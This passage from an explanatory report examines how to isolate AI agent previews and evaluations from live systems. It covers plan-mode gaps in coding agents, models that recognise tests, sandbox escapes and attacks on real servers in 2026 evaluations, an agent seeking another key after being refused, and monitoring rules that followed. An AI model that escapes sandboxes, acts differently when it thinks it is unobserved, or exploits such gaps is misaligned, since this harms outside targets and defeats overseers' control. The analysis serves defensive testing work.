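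The approval also has to identify the plan exactly. The usual method is a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If *P* is the complete list of commands that the engineer saw, the system stores *H*(*P*) when she approves it. Before starting, the executing program calculates the hash of its own list, *P*′, and proceeds only if:

*H*(*P*′) = *H*(*P*)

Changing the stopping time from 6 to 7 a.m. would change the hash, and the program would refuse to run.

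Matching the commands isn't enough, though, because the same commands can have different effects. If the reservoir holds 2,200 cubic metres at 10 p.m., the approved schedule takes it to 6,200. The engineer's approval should therefore include the conditions under which the forecast holds. With demand as predicted, the schedule is safe only if:

1,500 ≤ *V*(10 p.m.) ≤ 2,000

Outside that range, the program should stop and require a new preview. The approval should also expire, or someone could run a January schedule in August.

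A strict match makes it harder to react when something breaks. Suppose pump 1 fails at 3 a.m. and the utility loses three hours of its pumping, or 900 cubic metres. Pump 2 should then run until 9 a.m. to make up the loss, but the approved list has it stopping at 6. The engineer can approve the longer run in advance as a branch of the plan, and the simulator can preview it along with the main case. Failures that nobody anticipated need either a person on call or an agent with some discretion, and the preview can't guarantee what that agent will do.

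### Planning modes in coding agents

Many programmers already use a form of plan approval. In a coding agent's planning mode, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, and it is supposed to change nothing until the user approves. These modes are good evidence about whether products actually keep planning separate from acting, but they provide little evidence about forecasts because they don't simulate a plan's effects. Some products enforce the separation with permissions that the software checks regardless of what the model writes, while others only tell the model not to make changes.

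*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) found that the planning mode of Anthropic's coding agent restricted the model only through instructions. The software repeatedly sent the model reminders that it was in read-only mode, but the tools for editing files were still available. The plan was an ordinary text file.

Anthropic's 2026 documentation describes a firmer restriction. *Choose a permission mode* states that edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan, and Anthropic explains elsewhere that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. The block doesn't apply to sessions in which the user has made a "bypass permissions" mode available. The 2025 article may describe that exception, since the programmer who wrote it habitually gave the agent every permission. Anthropic may equally have strengthened plan mode since then.

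The bypass mode is a large exception. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in it. Users who switch from it to planning rely largely on the model to follow instructions.

Cursor's bug reports suggest a similar weakness. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a user of a December 2025 version reported that Cursor changed several files before there was a plan to review, especially when running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A reply called this "a bug on our side with model-specific behavior" and suggested switching to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. A permission check would have blocked the edits whichever model requested them, so the difference between models suggests that Cursor was relying mainly on instructions, which some models followed better than others.

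There are also reports of the fault with models other than Gemini. A reply in *Plan gets executed even if I didn't ask for it* links to a report of the same behaviour with the model Composer 1. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a user reported it on a March 2026 version running Claude 4.6 Opus, but that report comes with no confirmation.

Other products use software to block edits but leave different gaps, according to xAI's *Plan Mode*, Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, and the documentation for Gemini CLI and for AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells Codex users who want to plan without making changes to switch to a read-only mode. The unofficial guide codexlog explains that Codex's separate planning mode relies only on instructions.

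| Product | What blocks changes during planning | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | A permission check on edits | Shell commands that a second model or the user approves; edits in sessions with bypass available |
| xAI's agent | Rejection of every edit except to the plan file | Writing to files through the shell; edits by helper agents, which the block doesn't cover |
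| Continue | Removal of the editing tools and the terminal | Any outside tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Gemini CLI | A policy engine that enforces a read-only state | Whatever the user's own rules allow, including general rules written with other modes in mind |
| AgentScope, with the shell enabled | Denial of the editing tools | Changes through the shell, which only an instruction forbids |
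| OpenAI's Codex, in read-only mode | The computer's operating system | Actions that the user approves |

The shell, which runs typed commands, appears so often in the right-hand column because agents need it to investigate, for example by listing and searching files. It can also overwrite those files. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software. If the water utility connected its pump controller to Continue as an MCP tool, planning mode would protect every file in the project but still let the agent operate the pumps.

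Users seem to take plans seriously. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is some reason to ask users to approve a whole plan once instead of approving each small step. But the gap probably overstates how much more carefully people read plans, because sending a plan back for changes takes little effort and a plan contains more to disagree with.

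Approving a plan in Claude Code also moves the session into another mode, and the user can choose one that lets the agent make edits without asking again. The agent can then take steps that weren't in the plan. Unattended runs may have no reviewer. In such runs, Tabnine's agent approves its own exit from planning mode and then executes everything without prompts.

A user can also be wrong about which mode is active. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions controlled from a phone or browser did not report their permission mode before version 2.1.202, so the screen could show the wrong one. The software still applied the real mode and showed permission prompts. But a user who saw "plan" while the session was in another mode could make a mode error, such as giving an instruction meant only for planning to a session that could carry it out.

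### Anthropic's hardware standard

AI agents have also begun to operate physical equipment directly. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents run laboratory and factory devices. Each device gets a driver that accepts simple commands to read or write a value, such as a temperature. The driver also produces a file listing what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits it will enforce.

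Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention simulated runs. The standard may still provide for them, and this couldn't be checked two days after the announcement because its text and security model were still unpublished, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis on a technology company's blog. SiLA 2, which has existed since 2018, already has a simulation mode.

The enforced limits are useful, but they don't distinguish a preview from an approved plan. Starting both pumps at 10 p.m. is well within the pumps' limits, so a driver would allow it either way. In a small test of the limits, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. If the faults were a random sample, though, a system that misses 39% of such faults would still block all six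 about one time in 20.

At the quantum computing company QuEra, the agents used real equipment instead of a preview. They rewrote a program for restoring a laser's frequency, tried each version on the live laser and repeated the cycle hundreds of times overnight. Live testing was reasonable because a failed attempt wasted only some time with the laser. A water utility couldn't experiment on a town's supply this way.

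QuEra got a fixed script from those nights, which then restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials with no agent involved. noze points out that agents produced reusable scripts or procedures in the other pilot projects too. Scripts suit plan approval well because a utility can preview a script, calculate its hash and run exactly what the engineer approved. None of this is possible with an agent that decides each step as it goes.

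### Tools simulated by a language model

Most equipment and software doesn't come with a simulator, so somebody has to write one. Ruan and colleagues (2023) offered an easier substitute, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. ToolEmu gave a language model the description of a tool and the agent's request, and the model wrote a plausible reply in the tool's place. An agent could appear to send money or delete files although no bank or file system was involved. The researchers used ToolEmu to look for dangerous behaviour in 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would also have been failures with real tools.

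This isolates a preview about as well as possible, because the code that would act on the world doesn't exist. But the emulating model must have no tools of its own. If the utility lets it query the pump controller to make its answers more realistic, the preview is connected to the plant again.

It is much weaker as a forecast. A language model asked what the reservoir will hold at 6 a.m. might answer 5,200 cubic metres, which sounds reasonable but is 600 too low. A utility should calculate such quantities with an equation and use the language model only for what equations don't cover, such as the wording of an alarm.

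A language model may also leave out failures it doesn't understand. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude responded to bubbles in a sample by repeating the transfer in the same well, which made more bubbles, until the researchers explained the cause. If the same model had been simulating the equipment, it might well have left out the bubbles, and the transfer would have passed the preview.

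Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute replayed the attacks of 2026 in emulated worlds of this kind. A model may notice that the world is emulated and behave differently. This is a serious weakness when the utility previews an agent that will keep making decisions during execution, but not when it previews a fixed script, which will run the same way regardless.

### Ordinary faults and adaptive planners

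A fair objection is that none of this needs a special theory of AI. NORAD had unlabelled test data and Knight Capital had leftover code, and neither case involved AI. Security engineers have long called a change to a plan between approval and execution a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. All the routes to the pumps would still exist if an engineer had written the schedule on paper and typed it into the simulator. On this view, the utility needs separate credentials, a clean job queue and someone to check them.

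The objection is right about the routes and their remedies, but less convincing about how likely a program is to use a route that engineers have left open. A conventional program stops with an error when its password is rejected, whereas the PocketOS agent looked for another key. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaving agents includes attempted changes to a production database and the upload of an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these to models taking initiative that users had not intended. A forgotten connection that was harmless for ten years because no program had a reason to try it becomes a greater risk once a planner is looking for ways to finish its task.

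A planner may also be able to operate the control that approves its plan. According to Anthropic, the model that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode blocks the agent by default from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window, because the agent could use them to operate its own controls. This rule is a precaution and doesn't show that an agent has done this, but few older programs would have needed it.

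Searching through many plans tends to select those whose cost the simulator underestimates. Suppose 100 schedules would really all cost the same, and the simulator's estimates of a night's cost have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £40. The schedule that looks cheapest will, on average, look about £100 cheaper than it is. With 10,000 schedules, the gap grows to about £154. Any optimising program has this problem, and a planner that can invent new kinds of schedule can come across more of the simulator's mistakes.

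The same selection could in principle favour previews that leak into the live system. The pump described earlier runs for a minute whenever the simulator requests its maximum flow. On an evening when the reservoir is below its reserve, each request adds 5 cubic metres, so the next preview starts from a slightly higher level. A planner that repeats whatever came before a better score would learn to request the pump's maximum flow more often. It would then be filling the reservoir through previews, without having planned to and without anyone having approved a schedule. Nobody has documented such a case, and it requires both a live connection and a read request with side effects, but a utility with a digital shadow could easily have both.

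## Which barriers hold and what they cost in realism

A preview that receives live sensor data gives the water utility better forecasts, but the connection that carries the data may also reach the pumps. Other tests involve the same trade-off between realism and isolation, which is most awkward with AI models because they may detect that they are being tested.

Realism and isolation arguably conflict. A test shows how a system will behave in live use only if the system behaves the same way in the test. A system that recognises a test may behave differently, so the test has to look real. But a system that can't recognise the test will take the same actions as in live use, including harmful ones. Something outside the system must therefore block the effects of those actions, and that barrier can make the test less realistic.

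Testers do not always have to choose between safe tests and informative ones, because how much the two conflict depends on the system and on what the testers want to find out.

### What an unrealistic test can still show

A test of ability can be useful without looking real. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a model that completes a task has conclusively shown it can do at least that much. A model that breaks into an invented company's network has the skill to break into networks of that kind, even if it knew the company was invented. It is less clear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

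A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might have succeeded with tools or information that a real attacker would have had. Testers therefore need more realism to conclude that a model is harmless than to show that it is dangerous. Realism can also lower the estimate of danger, because a model that succeeds on an unmonitored network might be caught on a monitored one. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's move from public capture-the-flag exercises to its own, more complex simulated networks. One reason for the move was that the public exercises poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

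Tests of conduct depend much more on realism. If a model leaves a stranger's server alone when the server is obviously fake, that is very little evidence of what it would do with a real one.

### Systems that recognise tests

A simple order router runs the same code on the same input whether or not anyone is testing it. If it behaves differently in live use, the cause is a difference in its surroundings, such as a slower network or an old flag, and engineers can look for those differences one at a time.

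Programmers can write ordinary software to recognise a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that used steering, speed and other readings to detect official emissions tests. The full pollution controls ran only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI model can recognise tests even if nobody has programmed it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so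 the best current ones would probably score above 83%.

Models also suspect tests where there are none. Anthropic took the transcripts of its 2026 incidents, stopped them just before a harmful step, and asked nine models whether the systems were real, which they were. In the two incidents where the original models had decided that the internet was simulated, Mythos 5.1 did best, acknowledging that the systems were real 65% and 79% of the time. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so between 0% and 22% of the time. The models had been wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which probably explains some of the wrong answers.

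A high detection rate can be weak evidence that a model can tell tests from live execution, because a model that calls everything a test will identify every test. Mythos 5 recognised at least part of the pretence in most runs of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, but it had also called the real internet a simulation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in live use. Reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR warned that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. If a model behaves well because it thinks somebody is checking, its good results overstate how well it would behave otherwise. METR added that it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incident. In the hacking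 exercise, by contrast, the models did severe harm only when they thought something was fake, so a test they recognised as fake may have overstated the danger.

A more convincing test could therefore sometimes be safer. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and so did less harm. Testers can't rely on this, because they don't know beforehand how a model will behave when it thinks everything is real, which is what the test is meant to find out.

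### Why AISI had left the internet on

AISI had left internet access on to match a human attacker's conditions, and it called this common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought that models with alignment training did not need to be told not to deceive people.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Given the unrestricted access and the disabled safety filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". According to the security company NeuralTrust, both versions of the exercise could be solved without the open internet. If so, the models needed the connection only for tools and information, and AISI could have copied what they were likely to need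 onto a server inside the test network.

Without internet access, the test would have lacked any tools nobody thought to copy. A capable model might search for a newly published weakness or download an obscure program, and the test would have missed that part of its ability. That loss is real, but much smaller than giving up the exercise.

The server holding the copies has to be sealed off too. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the model had to exploit an internal package manager, a program that supplies software to other machines, to get out and gain control of a machine connected to the internet.

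### What has to go wrong

Barriers differ in what has to happen before they fail and in how much of the test they take away.

| Barrier | What must go wrong for it to fail | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The person or model misreads, forgets or disregards it | Very little, unless the wording gives away the solution |
| Label | Someone on the route misses it, or a program drops or ignores it | Anyone who sees it knows about the test |
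| Mode switch | Somebody leaves it in the wrong position, or it doesn't cover every output | Only the last step, if everything before it runs normally |
| Second person's approval | The second person makes the same mistake or can't see what will happen | Delay, which matters when the test is of speed |
| Blocked network | Somebody leaves a route open, or the system under test finds a flaw | Outside tools, live data and real services |
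| Absent credential | A key that works is within reach, or a key permits more than its owner realises | Any step that needs permission |
| Absent equipment | Somebody connects the equipment | Any evidence of how the real equipment responds |

Testers can't verify in advance that an instruction, a label or an approval will work when something is about to go wrong, because that depends on what a person or a model will notice and decide. Hawaii's two-person rule, for example, depends on the second person's attention. However, testers can check whether a connection, a key or a pump is present before they begin, and the result doesn't depend on what the system under test believes.

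Keeping live equipment out of a test is the strongest barrier, but it usually reduces realism the most. For example, NORAD's separate test centre could not replace its radar tests. Withholding a credential often gives the best protection for the realism lost. The PocketOS agent could have done all its staging work without a key to the live database.

A blocked network is less secure than it looks against a capable model. OpenAI's models left a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, so the barrier could fail even if the testers had overlooked nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search of recent internal evaluations for the same problem. The search found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to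 a break-in outside the sandbox.

Instructions are a weak barrier but have almost no downside, so there is little reason to leave them out. But counting on them is a mistake. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australia's November 2026 guidance for organisations testing AI agents, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a strict definition of isolation in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They wanted to keep users of a shared computer from learning one another's secrets, but the definition also applies to tests. A test does not interfere with a live system if the system would look exactly the same without the test.

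Let *w* be any sequence of live and test commands, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the test commands deleted. Let out(*w*) be everything that people and equipment on the live side can observe after *w*. Noninterference requires, for every possible *w*:

out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*))

At the water utility, a short sequence and its purged version might look like this:

| Commands | Live equipment afterwards |
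|---|---|
| The operator opens a valve; the test orders pump 2 to start | Valve open, pump 2 off |
| The operator opens a valve | Valve open, pump 2 off |

The right-hand entries match, so this sequence passes. If the first row ended with pump 2 running, the test would have interfered.

The definition also covers effects that nobody commanded. Without the network scan that Duggan described, the robotic arm would have stayed still, so the scan interfered with the live system even though it sent no command to move. But *out* has to include everything that matters. If the engineers omit the pump controller's response time, a test that severely slows the controller will still pass.

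One matching pair proves little, because the equation has to hold for every sequence of commands. Ten possible commands give 10²⁰ sequences of length 20. Engineers therefore have to prove noninterference from the system's design, or arrange the equipment so that no route exists from the test to the live side.

Noninterference restricts only what travels from the test to the live system, so live data can travel freely the other way. The utility could send the reservoir's level to the simulator through a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The simulator could not send requests to the pump controller, so it could not set off a self-test by accident. It also could not request a lost reading, so the plant would have to send each reading more than once.

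It is therefore easier to isolate a test that needs realistic inputs than one that needs realistic consequences. The reservoir simulator mostly needs inputs. A model in a hacking exercise needs consequences, because it has to send requests and see the responses. A data diode cannot provide internet access, since web servers send pages only in response to requests.

Perfect noninterference would also make a plan preview useless, because its results could never influence the pumps. The engineer's approval therefore has to be an exception. The utility can require noninterference for everything else, so that only an approved plan passes from the preview to the plant.

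### Why counting barriers misleads

If each of *n* barriers fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, then all of them fail together with probability *q*ⁿ. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 tests would all fail together once in a million tests.

Now suppose that one mistake, such as copying a live configuration file into the test system, defeats every barrier at once, and that it happens with probability *c*. If the mistake happens, everything fails. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − *c*, the barriers still have to fail separately. The total probability of failure is:

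*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

With *q* at 1% and *c* at one in 1,000 (both invented), extra barriers soon stop helping.

| Barriers | Failure if independent | Failure with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.100001% |

With three barriers, the real risk is about 1,000 times the figure obtained by multiplying the barriers' individual failure probabilities, and a fourth barrier reduces the risk by almost nothing. Halving the chance of the shared mistake would halve the risk.

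Barriers that look different can fail for the same reason, which can make the shared cause hard to spot. Mythos 5's own restraint and the monitor that Anthropic later tried on its transcript both failed because the model claimed that the internet was simulated. A monitor that sees only actions and results therefore adds more protection than a second one that reads the same reasoning.

Anthropic acknowledged that, in the July incidents, it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

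### Six runs in 141,006

Large numbers of tests turn rare failures into likely ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported six runs with break-ins out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every future run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during another 20,000 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^20,000 ≈ 57%

The runs were not independent, because four of the six repeated one exercise and attacked the same company. Counting each exercise once leaves three incidents, which lowers the estimate to about 35%.

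That figure isn't reliable either, because all three exercises came from the same supplier and depended on the same kind of mistake. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the supplier, Irregular, was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. The risk of a break-in depended far more on whether a run used an open environment than on chance during the run.

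Suppose, for example, that all 20,000 runs use one environment, which has a 1% chance of being open to the internet. One run in 235 leads to a break-in if the environment is open, and none does if it is closed. The average rate is still one in 23,500, but the chance of at least one break-in falls from 57% to about 1%. If the environment is open, the testers should expect about 85 break-ins.

Running half as many tests would lower the 57% to about 35% if the risks are independent, but would leave the 1% almost unchanged if the tests share one environment. In a shared environment, checking the connection before the first run could remove nearly all of that 1%.

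The count was incomplete, since Anthropic later found the seventh run. At AISI, where internet access was intentional, 10 of 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions, or about one in 12. The models and exercises were different, but the gap is too large for either figure to serve as a general rate at which AI models attack outsiders.

### The 2026 rules for testing AI models

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and said it was following them itself. By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers must first determine whether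 they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Before a test begins, the model has to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this check inside a second sandbox. Testers must also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because models often look for other ways to finish a task when the intended target is offline.

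Every prompt must list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a barrier fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and a model that trusts it has a reason to think any internet it finds is simulated.

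This change is sensible and takes almost no effort, but it may not be enough. In Anthropic's own experiments, a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and the rules don't require testers to repeat the limits during a run. Explicit limits take little away from a test of hacking skill, but a tester who states every boundary learns nothing about how the model treats unstated ones, and real users leave many unstated. Testers have to study this separately, in a fully simulated world where crossing a boundary harms nobody.

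The last requirement is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor must check each run against the scope of the exercise and, if a run goes outside it, alert a person and end the exercise. For its internal tests, Anthropic built a program that blocks escape attempts before they run.

Monitoring also conflicts with realism, because a hacking exercise consists of conduct that safety filters are supposed to block. Anthropic tested the filters from its released models on transcripts of three incidents and found that they would have stopped all three. But the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack, and they would have ended a proper exercise just as quickly.

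The monitor used in Claude Code's auto mode is more selective. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. Auto mode denies individual actions and lets the model try something else, and Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block. Ending the run at the first alarm is stricter. Even if each action had only a 7% chance of raising an alarm, independent of the others, a run would have about a 97% chance of ending within 50 actions, though the harm might already have happened by then.

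That strictness means false alarms can end long runs early. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, a run of 2,000 actions would have about an 86% chance of being stopped by mistake, and the testers would learn little about long attacks. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, which is encouraging, but the company built them after the incidents and with that behaviour in mind.

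AISI made similar changes. In its August report, it promised finer control of network access, monitoring during each run, and checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. Finer control could mean allowing downloads from one software server and blocking everything else. AISI already had such controls in all its other evaluations. Its staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

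AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had made the promised changes to network access, monitoring and evaluation design, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work. The Australian guidance adds credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown, both of which shorten a failure.

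### Separate tests for trading algorithms

The European Union had already made the separation of testing and production a legal requirement for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires these firms to test their algorithms in an environment that is separate from production and used specifically for testing and development. The regulation defines production broadly, including the connections that carry orders to trading venues, market data, databases and risk controls.

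This rule addresses mistakes like Knight Capital's in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend rehearsal. It would have done much less to prevent the larger loss in August 2012, because the faulty code was already on a production server. A separate test system with the new code on every machine would have run correctly, so it would not have revealed the fault.

A separate environment also can't fully reproduce a market. If engineers replay past prices, those prices stay the same however many shares the algorithm buys. In a real market, a large buy order pushes the price up and other traders respond, so an algorithm that looks profitable in the replay may lose money when it trades live.

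The regulation deals with this by requiring a firm to set limits before it first deploys an algorithm, on such things as the number and value of orders, the size of positions and the number of venues. The first days of trading are then partly a live test, with real effects but limited losses. This works for trading because a firm can make an order small and absorb the loss. It doesn't work for a missile warning sent to a state, which can't be scaled down, or for a break-in to a stranger's server, where the owner hasn't consented to even a limited intrusion.

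### The filters at Heathrow Terminal 5

A barrier that works perfectly during a test can cause harm if it stays in place afterward. After moving into Heathrow's Terminal 5, British Airways told a parliamentary committee that engineers testing the baggage system had installed software filters that kept messages about invented bags from reaching live systems elsewhere at the airport. Nobody removed the filters before the terminal opened on 27 March 2008.

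As a result, the terminal's baggage system did not receive information about real bags transferring from other airlines. It did not recognise those bags when they arrived, so it sent them to be sorted by hand.

Over the first five days, British Airways cancelled about 500 flights and misplaced more than 23,000 bags. The filters were one of several causes. Staff had trouble finding parking spaces and getting through security, many did not know the building well, and other parts of the baggage software failed. Published accounts don't give the number of bags delayed by the filters alone.

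The fault was easy to miss because a filter that blocks test messages produces no errors when it works. The engineers wanted no messages about transfer bags before the opening, but on opening day the absence of those messages meant that the system was failing.

An expiry date would have removed the filters automatically. But if the opening had been delayed by a month, the filters would have expired while tests were still running, and invented bags would have appeared in the live systems. It is safer to make removing each filter a required step in the launch, and then to follow one real transfer bag from another airline's aircraft to its connecting flight.
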